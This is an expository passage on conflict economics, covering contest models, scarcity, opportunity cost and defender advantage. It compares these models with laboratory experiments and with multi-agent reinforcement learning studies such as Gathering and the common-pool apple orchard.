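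Two other studies used learning methods further from trial and error. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) applied several methods that repeatedly adjust whole strategies, using payoffs calculated from the rules. In two-agent contests with m at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, these methods reached equilibrium in under a tenth of a second for equal bidders and under two seconds for unequal ones. The result at 1.5 is encouraging because the gradual-adjustment proofs do not cover that value. In *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (2025), buyers competed in Tullock contests with resources they had bought. The learning algorithms again converged, though the study was mainly about the resources' prices.

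Noel (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto*, trained a Q-learner on a game in which commanders divide troops among battlefields. The learner easily beat a single opponent that played at random. This comes close to testing the model, but beating a random opponent takes a good reply to random play, which may be nothing like an equilibrium strategy.

### When payoffs are noisy

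The remaining study suggests what happens under less favourable conditions. Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, asked why people in laboratory contests usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Researchers had attributed this to a love of winning, spite or attitudes to risk. Masiliūnas suspected that people couldn't learn the best choice from the results they saw.

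In the first experiment, 144 people each played 40 rounds against changing opponents. In every round they had 8 points and could invest any whole number of them in a contest for a prize of 8 points. In equilibrium each player invests 2, and investing more is never the best reply to any investment by the opponent. Some people played a lottery for the whole prize, with odds that depended on the two players' investments. Others split the prize, with shares equal to those odds. In rounds 11 to 30, everyone could look up what each alternative investment would have earned.

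By the last ten rounds, people who split the prize were investing 1.99 points on average, and in 88% of pairs both players chose exactly 2. In the lottery, people invested 3.28 on average, and both players chose 2 in 3% of pairs. Masiliūnas also reversed the risk by making the contest safe and putting the points people held back into a lottery. If people overspent because they enjoy gambling, they should then have invested less than 2. They invested 2.60, which fits the learning explanation better. Both aids seem to be necessary, because in a second experiment people who never saw the alternative earnings overspent even when they split the prize.

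Masiliūnas simulated reinforcement learners in the same 40-round game, a thousand times for each of four settings. The learners raised or lowered their estimate of each investment according to what it earned. For the first ten rounds, results hardly differed between versions of the contest. Once the learners could see what other investments would have earned, those who split the prize played the equilibrium more often than the rest, and they continued to do so after the information was removed. This gap appeared in every setting.

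The lottery is hard to learn from because luck hides the small differences between choices. Against a rival who invests 2, investing 2 earns 10 points on average and investing 3 earns 9.8, but a single result swings by 8 points depending on who wins the draw. It takes around 3,000 tries of each investment to tell reliably which is better, more than a person in a laboratory will ever get. A learner with millions of steps might get that many, but its rivals will have changed by then.

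In simulated worlds, a fight usually ends with a winner and a loser, so learners face the lottery version, and they seldom see what another action would have yielded. If they fight more or less than the model predicts, an experimenter can give each side its expected share instead and see whether the gap disappears. If it does, the noise in the outcomes caused the gap, and the formula may be correct.

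Spending also depends on what people see of their rivals. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) found that when people split the prize, their spending converged to equilibrium if they saw only their own earnings, and was higher if they also saw their rivals' choices and earnings. In lottery contests, the extra information lowered spending. A basic reinforcement learner resembles the people who saw only their own earnings, so it is better compared with them than with people who could watch and copy the winner.

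### When learners hold back

Learners can also depart from the one-period equilibrium because they have found a strategy that yields more over repeated rounds. In the guns-and-butter example with m at 1, both agents get 100 units if neither arms and 50 if both arm as the model predicts. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each stays unarmed until the other arms, then arms with 50 units in every later round. An agent that arms first gets 199 units once and 50 in every later round. Staying unarmed yields more if the discount factor γ is above about 0.66. Most experimenters set γ well above that, so two learners that stay unarmed would contradict the one-period model but still be acting rationally.

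Pricing experiments provide evidence that learners can arrive at this kind of restraint. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners repeatedly set prices as competing firms. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. After one undercut the other, both charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. To learn such a pattern, a program has to observe its rivals' recent actions. Q-learners in this literature often do, as in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), where each firm observes all firms' actions over the last few periods.

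Economists disagree about how robust collusion between learning algorithms is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reviews work finding that Q-learners don't collude at all if they explore enough, and notes that nobody has shown Q-learning to be common in real pricing. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which collusion broke down once the learned policies moved from their training environment to the market. But collusion persisted in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), where players chose how much their algorithms explored, although they chose too much exploration for it to flourish.

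Economists also disagree about whether high prices always reflect collusion. Some think that certain algorithms just fail to compete, with no threat holding the prices up. The difference matters for conflict because a result by Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, implies that restraint in a contest needs a threat. They studied two-player contests with an equilibrium in which either player would be strictly worse off by changing their own effort. They proved that in such contests, even an intermediary who chooses both players' efforts cannot keep them low unless it can punish a player who walks away.

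No-regret learners earn an average reward that ends up at least as high as any single fixed action would have earned against the same opponents. The same proof implies that their long-run play in these contests has to approach the equilibrium. Standard deep reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, so its learners might settle on restraint or get stuck.

It is hard to predict from pricing whether restraint would emerge in a guns-and-butter game. A firm that keeps its price high while a rival undercuts it loses some sales, but under the ratio form an unarmed agent loses everything to an armed one. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people, particularly where cooperation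 was risky. Lasting disarmament among Q-learners therefore looks less likely than high prices, at least when m is large or a single defeat is very damaging.

If learners arm less than the model predicts, an experimenter can find out why by forcing one of them to arm for a single round. If its rival arms in response and both later disarm, the threat of punishment is keeping the peace, and the right comparison is a model of repeated conflict. If the rival doesn't react, the two probably haven't reached equilibrium, and training one of them further against a frozen copy of the other should lead it to arm.

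## How scarcity changes the incentive to attack

In the basic guns-and-butter model, halving both agents' resources also halves their arming, so each still puts the same fraction of its resources into arming. That result depends on everything the agents produce being open to seizure. Often, though, agents fight over goods that exist whether or not anyone works, and what they produce themselves is safe. In that case, two changes that most people would call scarcity should have opposite effects on fighting. For example, two neighbours might each have a walled garden and fight only over the fish in a pond between them. If there are fewer fish, they should fight less because there is less to gain. Worse soil in the gardens should make them spend more hours fighting over the pond, since an hour of gardening is worth less.

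### A contested pool with secure production

Let Z be the value of the fish and β the goods an agent gets from each unit of resource it puts into its garden. Agent 1 has R units, arms with G₁ of them and expects to end up with

V₁ = p₁Z + β(R − G₁)

One more unit of arming raises its chance of winning the pool and costs it β units of garden produce. At the best choice the two are equal:

(∂p₁/∂G₁) × Z = β

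Under the ratio form, the rise in the chance of winning is m/(4G) when both agents arm with G, as in the basic model. So mZ/(4G) = β, and

G* = mZ/(4β)

In the basic model β cancelled, because higher productivity raised the value of the goods at stake just as much as the cost of arming. Here it raises only the cost. With m at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Situation | Pool (Z) | Productivity (β) | Arming per agent |
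|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| Poorer gardens | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Fewer fish | 50 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Both | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |

Arming depends only on the ratio of the fish stock, Z, to garden yields, β. A drought that halves both leaves arming at 25 units, although everyone is poorer. If the drought halves garden yields, arming falls to 20 units when it kills 60% of the fish and rises to 30 when it kills only 40%.

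R does not appear in the formula at all. An agent whose resource falls from 100 to 50 units still arms with 25, which is now half of what it has instead of a quarter. An experimenter who measured the share of time spent fighting would report a rise in aggression, while one who counted strikes would report no change. (An agent with fewer than 25 units would arm with everything it had.)

The formula holds only for m up to 2. Beyond that, each agent would spend more on arming than its half of the pool is worth, so it would do better to stay out of the contest.

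Each of n identical agents arms with m(n − 1)Z/(n²β) units. When m and β are 1 and the agents contest 100 fish, each agent arms with 25 units if there are two agents and 9 if there are ten. Crowding therefore makes each agent less aggressive, but total arming still rises from 50 units to 90.

### Opportunity cost and rapacity

Economists call the response to β the opportunity-cost effect and the response to Z the rapacity effect. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2021), in *The role of markets on resource conflicts*, derived both from a model in which agents divide their time between producing one good and fighting over another. When agents can trade the two goods at a fixed price, the formula above gives the equilibrium, with m = 1 and Z equal to the size of the pool times its price, so a higher price increases fighting just as a larger pool does. The study of Colombia mentioned earlier fits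 both effects, since conflict rose when the price of oil, which armed groups could seize, went up, and fell when the price of coffee, which people had to grow, went up.

Dickson and colleagues then removed the market, so agents had to eat the fish they won and no longer cared only about their total sale value. Each fish is then worth more to an agent the fewer it has. For example, the benefit of having r fish might be −2500/r, measured in garden produce. With 100 fish in the pond and an equal split, each agent has 50, and one more fish is worth one unit of produce. Equilibrium arming is 25 units, as before. If the number of fish halves, each agent has 25, and one more is worth four units of produce. A unit of arming wins half as many fish, but each is four times as valuable, so the benefit of arming doubles and equilibrium arming rises to 50 units, reversing the rapacity effect.

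The reversal happens only if the value of one more fish rises proportionally faster than the number of fish falls. If that value only doubled when the number of fish halved, arming would stay at 25. The opportunity-cost effect can reverse in the same way. When the garden supplies something the agents badly need, poorer soil may make them garden more and fight less. Dickson and colleagues found that the same conditions apply even in a market if the fighters are large enough to move its prices.

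Dickson and colleagues point to Rwanda, where more killings occurred in places with less land per person, and to conflicts over communal land in Ethiopia and Kenya during droughts. These cases fit the reversed effect better than the standard one. But they do not test the condition, because Dickson and colleagues did not estimate how much people there valued an extra unit of land or food.

A standard reinforcement learner gets one point for each apple, whether it is the first or the hundredth, so it resembles an agent that sells at a fixed price, and the standard effects should apply. But if agents can starve, a smaller pool of food could cause more fighting. An agent that dies loses all its later reward, so the food that keeps it alive is worth far more than the rest.

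### People with and without a way to produce

*Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment at Leiden University that tested whether people fight less when they can produce. Each attacker faced the same defender for 60 rounds, and each had 20 units per round. If the attacker spent more on attack than the defender spent on defence, the attacker took everything the defender had left. Otherwise both kept what they had not spent.

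In 62 pairs, people could only fight or save. In another 59 pairs, either person could also earn 30 units by putting enough into production. The amount needed was randomly set at 9 or 17 units each round, so a defender often didn't have enough units for both production and a strong defence.

The larger investment always wins in this contest, so there is no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one amount. Players have to vary their spending unpredictably, and the formula for G* doesn't apply. The theory still gives average amounts to compare with what people did:

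| Average spending on conflict, out of 20 units | Predicted | Observed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without production | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Attackers with production | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Defenders without production | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Defenders with production | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Both attackers and defenders spent less when they could produce, as the researchers expected. However, the theory predicted almost no change for attackers. Production makes each unit spent on attack more costly, but it also gives the defender more to steal, and the two effects nearly cancel, as they do in the formula when Z and β change together. Attackers nonetheless cut their spending by over 40%, mainly because they stopped spending more than the equilibrium amount. The theory's predicted spending levels were about right when people could produce, but it underestimated how much spending would fall.

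With production, fighting became less intense but not clearly less frequent. In rounds where people spent anything on conflict, they spent 54% of their units without production and 38% with it. The share of rounds with any conflict spending fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Attackers won about as often, in 30% of rounds without production and 27% with it. Both sides earned more with production, but the gap between them grew because attackers reached the production target in 68% of rounds and defenders in 59%. Defenders also produced less after a round in which the attacker had spent heavily on attack, while attackers responded little to what defenders had done.

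The theory also predicts that attacks become more common once production is so demanding that defenders can't both produce and protect themselves. Reddmann and colleagues conclude that production reduces conflict only if it isn't too demanding. Their experiment compared demanding production with no production, so it didn't test that claim. An experiment on the β kind of scarcity would have to vary the production target or reward between groups.

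### Simulated droughts

Hassani-Mahmooei and Parris (2012), in *Why might climate change not cause conflict?*, varied scarcity in a simulation based on the economics of conflict. Their agents divide effort between producing, protecting themselves, stealing resources such as land or water, and stealing other agents' products. The agents learn by trial and error, though they are not reinforcement learners in the usual sense. Each agent occasionally tries a random new combination of activities, remembers which combination has worked best and passes its strategy on to its offspring. Agents protect themselves more if others have robbed them recently.

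Shortages of land had little effect. In one run with a moderate shortage, effort spent on stealing products rose by about 25%, but it rose by a similar amount when there was no shortage. On average, runs with land shortages did not differ significantly from runs without them.

This is roughly what the contested-pool formula predicts when Z and β fall together, since agents with less land produce less and have less worth stealing. Hassani-Mahmooei and Parris give this as one reason their agents stayed peaceful. They also found that victims protected themselves better as theft increased, which made further theft less profitable. Production fell less when they let agents move away from a water shortage.

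A shortage of water for irrigation had a larger effect. Agents put more than 35% of their effort into production in the basic simulation, almost 30% in mild shortages, and a little over 25% in longer, more widespread ones. In a sample run, they replaced production mostly with theft of other agents' products, and largely returned to producing once the shortage ended. The loss of productivity evidently mattered more than the smaller amount to steal, so this looks like the opportunity-cost effect.

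Drinking water is the hardest case for the simple formula. Agents drink it but can't use it to produce anything, so a shortage reduces Z without changing β, which should reduce fighting. Instead, theft of water rose. When the shortage covered 10% of the map, some agents that had only been producing also began to steal water, but only temporarily. At 20% the change was permanent, and above 50% nearly every kind of agent was stealing water. This matches the case Dickson and colleagues describe, where people fight harder for something vital as it runs out. The simulation's best-known result, that mild scarcity does not cause conflict, therefore depends on which resource is scarce.

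Where a shortage occurs also matters. When the researchers removed the land from four of the map's ten regions, agents there put almost 15% more effort than the overall average into stealing products. Theft was highest in the region farthest from the unaffected land, where the nearest victims were also poor. This suggests that agents stole because producing was worth little, rather than because rich neighbours had goods worth taking.

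These tests check only the direction of the effects. Once an agent chooses a strategy, a fixed rule sets how much effort goes into each activity, so the simulation can't show whether agents would settle on the amount the formula gives.

Seltzer (2019), in *The Evolution of Tribalism*, simulated herders in a landscape modelled on East Africa and found that scarcity increased conflict between tribes, especially over resources concentrated in a few places, such as wells. A tribe can drive others away from a well much more easily than from open pasture. In the model, a tribe fought if it expected fighting to leave its herds healthier than sharing would, and its chance of winning a battle followed the ratio form, with an exponent between 1 and 2.

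The herders may fight more than Hassani-Mahmooei's agents because the herders' animals die without water, and because fighting takes no time away from producing, although it can kill the fighters. More crowded worlds also had more battles, but part of that increase may just be due to agents meeting more often. The results also leave out the harshest environments, because Seltzer ran the simulation five million times and analysed only the 18,235 runs in which agents survived for 10,000 periods.

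### When an attack only removes a rival

In the best-known experiments on scarcity among reinforcement learners, an attack only excludes a rival temporarily. The payoff from attacking is therefore calculated differently than in a contested pool, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

Two agents share a patch where *a* units of food regrow at each step. Each can gather at most 1 unit per step, and food that nobody gathers doesn't build up. An attack takes 5 steps, during which the attacker gathers nothing, and then keeps the rival away for 25 steps.

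| Regrowth per step (a) | Each gathers when sharing | One gathers alone | Lost while attacking | Gained while rival is away | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The incentive to attack is strongest at an intermediate level of scarcity. When food is plentiful, removing a rival is pointless because there is already enough for both agents. Attacking becomes worthwhile when regrowth falls below about 1.67 units per step. The gain is largest at 1 unit per step, where an agent on its own can only just gather everything that regrows. Below that, the gain shrinks because there is less food to monopolise.

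Attacks won't necessarily be most common where food is scarcest. Whenever regrowth is 1 or less, an attack returns five times what the agent gives up to make it, so an agent that calculated perfectly would attack just as readily at 0.2 as at 1. If each attack also used up a fixed 3 units of stored food, attacks would become rarer at the scarce end, because the net gain would be 7 when regrowth is 1, 2 when it is 0.5 and −1 when it is 0.2. A learner might also miss a gain of 2 units even if it would notice a gain of 10.

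The number of agents matters too. If n agents share the patch and would still gather everything without one of them, removing a rival frees food for all the others, while the attacker alone pays for the attack. The attack then pays only if

25/(n − 1) > 5

or, in words, if the removal time divided by the number of remaining agents exceeds the length of the attack. With six agents the attacker just breaks even, and with more it loses, however scarce the food is. So adding agents to a patch and reducing its regrowth both leave less food for each agent, but they can have opposite effects on the incentive to attack.

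### The Gathering game

The classic test of scarcity among reinforcement learners is Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two agents move around a grid and get one point for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a set number of steps, and the researchers made apples scarcer by increasing that number. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. A rival hit twice disappears for a set number of steps, which the researchers also varied. Hits don't add or subtract points.

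The agents trained for 40 million steps in each version of the game. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired the beam while both were present. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less so where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When aggression changed later, it nearly always increased.

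The paper calls the removal time "conflict-cost", but only the victim loses that time. The attacker gets longer alone with the apples, which is why a higher "conflict-cost" can go with more conflict. In the invented example, with a regrowth rate of 1, doubling the removal time to 50 steps would raise the attacker's net gain from 10 units to 22.5.

Agents attacked more when removal lasted longer. This helps to rule out the explanation that agents fire more in poor worlds only because they have nothing better to do, since idle firing would not increase with removal time. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future reward, also attacked more, as one would expect if they attacked to collect apples later.

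When apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack, which closely matches the exclusion calculation. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) say in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, that aggression kept rising as apples became scarcer, and they report no fall at the extreme. The calculation allows for this because using the beam carries no fixed penalty and attacking still brings a net gain when there is little food.

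The contested-pool formula fits the results less well. If fewer apples meant only a smaller contested pool, Z, the agents should have fought less. If fewer apples also lowered the value of time spent gathering, β, then Z and β would have fallen together and arming should not have changed. Gathering differs from this model in that a rival does not reduce an agent's harvest when apples are plentiful. The game tests only the direction of scarcity's effect, because Leibo and colleagues did not calculate in advance how scarce apples had to be for attacking to be worthwhile.

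Leibo and colleagues also compared agents with small and large neural networks, and the larger networks attacked more at every level of scarcity. They explain that hitting a moving rival takes a larger network because it is harder to learn than picking apples. In another of their games, Wolfpack, two agents earn more by hunting together. Larger networks cooperated more in that game, because coordinating a hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone. When agents had a larger store of past experience to learn from, attacks in Gathering became less common, apparently because agents got better at dodging. If agents fight less than the economists' models predict, the reason may be that they haven't learned to aim.

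Finally, the researchers matched policies from the most peaceful worlds against policies from the most aggressive ones. In most cases where individual and collective interests conflicted, the result was a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking left an agent better off even against an aggressive rival. Two aggressive agents take turns having the apples to themselves, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has them to itself.

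### A stock that agents can exhaust

In Gathering, apples return on a timer no matter how many the agents have eaten. In the shared orchard of *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the agents create the scarcity themselves, because apples regrow more slowly when fewer are left nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple with more than four apples nearby, but only a 1% chance with one or two. With none nearby, nothing grows there until the next episode. Twelve agents share the orchard, and a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

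Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents learned not to use the beam because it gained them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that, at the worst point, all the apples were gone about halfway through an episode. The agents were then collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that when very few apples were left, an agent could save some for itself by removing a rival.

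As training continued, the agents also began to attack when more apples were left, and later when there were plenty. Meanwhile, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were picking apples, so the stock had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

Keeping a rival away from a well-stocked area saves more than the apples the rival would have eaten, because apples regrow faster where more are nearby. Over the 25 steps that a rival is away, an empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 93% chance of growing a new one, compared with 22% for a spot with one or two nearby. The simple exclusion calculation assumes constant regrowth, so it omits this benefit and would not predict attacks when apples are plentiful.

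The calculation for larger groups also seems to count against fighting among twelve agents, because eleven, including the attacker, would be left to share the food, and an attack would be worthwhile only if it took no more than two steps. However, attacking is more worthwhile in this game than it would be in one evenly shared patch, because a single hit is enough to remove a rival, the beam is wide enough to catch several rivals at once, and an attacker competes mainly with nearby agents.

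In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did, without exhausting the supply there. When all the agents could attack and walls divided the map into areas with a single entrance, the harvest became more unequal because the first agent to learn to guard an area could keep most of its apples. This result agrees with Seltzer's finding that concentrated resources attract more conflict, though guarding an entrance may require few strikes.

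The researchers also compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not. Late in training, attackers collected more than non-attackers no matter how many others attacked. The only equilibrium was for everyone to attack, although the group did best when seven agents did not attack.

None of this is a controlled test of scarcity, because the researchers didn't set the number of apples. Attacks began after the apples ran out, but by then the agents had also had 1,500 episodes to learn how to aim. An experimenter could separate the effects of scarcity and practice by taking agents from different points in training, placing them in orchards with different numbers of apples, and comparing how often they attack.

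### Experiments since 2025

A literature search, which may have missed some experiments, found none from 2025 or 2026 that repeat Gathering's test by varying the food supply while learners choose between gathering food and attacking one another. The closest it found was *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), which varied how fast food regrew in a world of predators and prey. When food regrew faster, there were more predators and, surprisingly, fewer prey.

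This fits the rapacity effect, since more food for the prey ultimately means more for predators to take. But predators and prey were separate populations, so no agent chose between producing and attacking. The result also concerns the number of predators rather than how often each attacked. Populations died out so often that only 5 of the 13 runs with the fastest regrowth were usable.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) built a world better suited to testing the contested-pool formula, because an agent can kill those in front of it and eat the resources they drop. Populations of more than 60,000 agents evolve without any reward signal. Predation emerged, and agents that could see evolved better attacking and foraging than those that couldn't. The main experiments varied the agents' senses and the size of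 the world, so they don't show how predation responds to the food supply.

Several recent papers use versions of the apple games with the level of scarcity fixed. In a two-agent game called Harvest, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that each agent gets about 0.3 points per step if both hold back and about 0.06 if both stun each other and strip the apples. That 80% drop combines the losses from fighting with those from overharvesting. According to the paper, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how many apples there are and how fast they regrow.

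*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which a hit only moves the victim to a random place on the map. Attacks fell towards zero under all but two of the algorithms tested. The exclusion calculation predicts this, because the victim can return to harvesting almost immediately and the attacker gets very little time alone. However, many of the algorithms were designed to produce fairer outcomes, which may also have given the learners less reason to attack.

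Scarcity can also push agents towards production. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), agents learned to water useful plants and remove the plants' competitors. The researchers varied how fast wild food grew and how much the agents valued the future. Larger farming populations were vulnerable to cheaters. If agents in such a world could also attack, they could respond to a shortage of wild food by farming, raiding farms or doing both, which is the choice the economists' models describe.

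Other recent studies vary scarcity without testing the choice between fighting and producing. When *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to a group of language-model agents, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, while the three small ones lasted to the end. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) let language models share or attack in a foraging world. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied agents that can overload a scarce resource but cannot seize it.

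Gathering is still used, and its current version would allow a sharper test than the original. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the map has about 120 places where apples grow, each apple returns after 25 steps, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. The map can therefore supply up to about 4.8 apples per step. Suppose that two agents play on it, that each can collect an apple every two steps when apples are plentiful, and that an attack takes 5 steps. Together they can collect only one apple per step, far less than the map can supply, so they have no reason to attack. By the exclusion calculation, attacking becomes worthwhile when apples take longer than about 144 steps to return, and the gain is largest at about 240 steps.

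An experimenter could measure the real harvesting speed and length of an attack, recalculate those figures before training, and then see where the learners begin to attack. They would need to measure harvesting speed again at each level of scarcity, because agents walk farther between apples when there are fewer.

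## How the cost and effectiveness of attack matter

In Gathering, an attack takes only a few steps and leaves the apples unharmed. In other simulated worlds, an attack can use up ammunition, miss its target, spoil the goods or hit a wall, and experimenters often change several of these conditions at once. The economists' models separate four factors: the resources an attack uses, its chance of success, the damage it does to the goods, and the defender's advantage.

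All four conditions affect whether a single attack is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an attack cost 7 units in all and succeeded half the time, so the loot had to exceed 14 units. If the attack uses 2 more units of ammunition, the loot must exceed 18. If its chance of success rises to 70%, the loot need only exceed 10. If the fight destroys 30% of the goods, the store must hold more than 20 units. If a wall cuts the attacker's chance to 30%, the store must hold more than about 23. But attackers and defenders also adjust how heavily they arm, and the four conditions affect that choice in quite different ways.

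### The defender's advantage

Under the ratio form, equally armed agents always have equal chances. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version that gives one side an edge:

p₁ = φG₁ᵐ / (φG₁ᵐ + (1 − φ)G₂ᵐ)

Here φ is agent 1's chance of winning when both sides have the same arms. When φ is 0.5, the formula reduces to the ordinary ratio form. When it is 0.8, agent 1 wins four out of five evenly armed fights, perhaps because it stands behind a wall. The defender usually has the advantage.

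Suppose the two agents fight over a contested pool Z and each unit of arming costs either of them c units of goods. One more unit raises agent 1's chance of winning by mp₁(1 − p₁)/G₁, and the same expression with G₂ holds for agent 2. Both therefore arm equally in equilibrium, so p₁ equals φ and

G* = mφ(1 − φ)Z/c

With Z at 100 and both m and c at 1, each agent arms with 25 units when φ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 9 when it is 0.9. When either side has an advantage, both arm less, because an extra unit does little to change a lopsided contest.

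The price c has the same effect as productivity β in the earlier contested-pool formula. Doubling c halves the number of units each agent buys, so its total spending on them stays the same. A count of strikes would therefore show half as much aggression, although the agents give up just as much food to fight.

In the guns-and-butter model, where agents fight over everything they produce, an agent with an advantage in fighting arms less and its rival arms more. With R at 100, m at 1 and φ at 0.8, the favoured agent puts 33 units into arms and its rival puts in 67, the same total of 100 as before. The favoured agent wins two-thirds of the time, so it expects to keep more of any extra output and has more reason to produce.

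### Why a cheaper attack can increase defence

Often only the attacker's price changes. Suppose a defender has a store of 100 units and pays 1 for each unit of guarding, while a raider pays a price c for each unit of raiding. Let φ be 0.5 and m be 1. The result depends on whether they choose at the same time or the raider sees the guard before deciding:

| Price of raiding (c) | Guarding, both choose at once | Raiding, both choose at once | Guarding, guard set first | Raiding, guard set first |
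|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 64 | 6.3 | 43.8 |

When the raider and defender choose at the same time, raiding and guarding both increase as the price of attack falls from 4 to 1. The raider's chance of success rises from 20% to 50%, and the defender gains more from an extra guard. As the price falls below 1, raiding keeps increasing but guarding declines, because the defender will probably lose the store anyway.

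A defender that sets its guard first can prevent all raids with 100/c units of guarding, where c is the price of a unit of raiding. Against that guard, even the first unit of raiding costs as much as it gains. Preventing raids takes 25 units of guarding at a price of 4 and 50 at a price of 2. At a price of 1 it would take 100, the value of the whole store, so the defender guards less and accepts some raids. When the price falls from 4 to 2, the defender's costs double, but a count of attacks would miss this because there are no raids at either price.

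Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, built a fuller model of this kind that separates offensive weapons from fortifications. They focused on an equilibrium in which nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and property is completely secure.

An attack can also become more effective without becoming cheaper. Suppose the price stays at 1 and the defender's advantage φ falls, with the guard still set first. The raider puts in nothing when φ is 0.8 and 25 units when it is 0.5. When φ is 0.2, it puts in only about 11, because a raider with a large advantage needs little effort. A raider with only 20 units would use none of them at 0.8, all of them at 0.5 and about half at 0.2.

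In *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation*, Carter and Anderton (2001) tested this pattern on people, using a later model by Grossman and Kim. The model predicts that as offence becomes more effective against defence, predators will go from no predation to full predation and then to partial predation. Over eight decision periods, people converged clearly on the predicted outcomes, mostly in the first few periods. Because the predicted effort rises and then falls, this result is better evidence than correctly predicting a change in only one direction.

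Reinforcement learners may struggle to maintain peace through deterrence. Once raids stop, a learner that guards its store gives up food on every step and sees no benefit. It may stop guarding until raids become profitable again, and the cycle could then repeat. Occasional exploratory raids would help preserve the guard if they were frequent enough for the learner to notice.

### When fighting destroys the goods

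Let d be the share of the goods that a fight destroys. In a contested pool, destruction has the same effect as starting with a smaller pool. If d is 0.4, each agent in the basic example arms with 15 units instead of 25.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that in the guns-and-butter model, a fixed rate of destruction doesn't change how much agents arm if they expect to fight. If fighting destroys 40% of output, an agent wins 40% less from an extra unit of arming, but the output it gives up for that unit would also have been worth 40% less after the fight. With R at 100 and m at 1, each agent still puts 50 units into arms and ends up with an average of 30 units of goods instead of 50.

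Destruction gives the agents a reason not to fight. If they divide the output according to their chances of winning, each gets 50 units, 20 more than from a fight. They can do better still by agreeing that each will get what it would expect from a fight plus half the goods that peace saves. Arms then affect only the part of the output that would survive a fight, so each agent cuts its arming to 37.5 units and receives 62.5.

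This deterrent weakens if a victory has lasting benefits. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also analyse two agents who contest a fixed resource in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the loser is eliminated and the winner no longer needs arms. If m is 1 and the agents care equally about both periods, they fight when fighting destroys less than 20% of the resource and settle when it destroys more. If they give the second period half as much weight, they fight only when the loss is below about 14%. More patient agents are thus harder to deter, which is at least consistent with patient learners being more aggressive in Gathering.

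### A human experiment on destruction

The models above assume that a fight does the same proportional damage however well armed the sides are. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) dropped this assumption and tested the consequences on 108 students. Pairs of players competed for a resource worth 100 experimental dollars per round, for an average of four rounds. In the first round, each player bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and then chose to share or fight.

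If both players chose to share, they divided the resource in proportion to their arms, but had to pay for those arms again in every round. If either chose to fight, a computer picked one permanent winner, with each player's chance of winning proportional to their arms. The winner took whatever survived of the resource in every round, and neither player paid for arms again. In one version of the game, a fight destroyed 10 dollars of the resource per round for each unit of arms, while in the other it destroyed 10 dollars per round however many arms the players had.

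The prediction comes from comparing the cost of staying armed in peace with the losses from a fight. Suppose the players hold A units of arms between them, at 10 dollars each. Peace means paying for the arms in three more rounds, which costs 30A dollars. When destruction depends on arms, a fight destroys 40A dollars over four rounds, so peace is cheaper whatever the value of A. If arms cost 30 dollars each, peace costs 90A dollars and fighting is better. When destruction is fixed, a fight destroys only 40 dollars in all, so fighting is better once the players hold two units between them, even at 10 dollars each.

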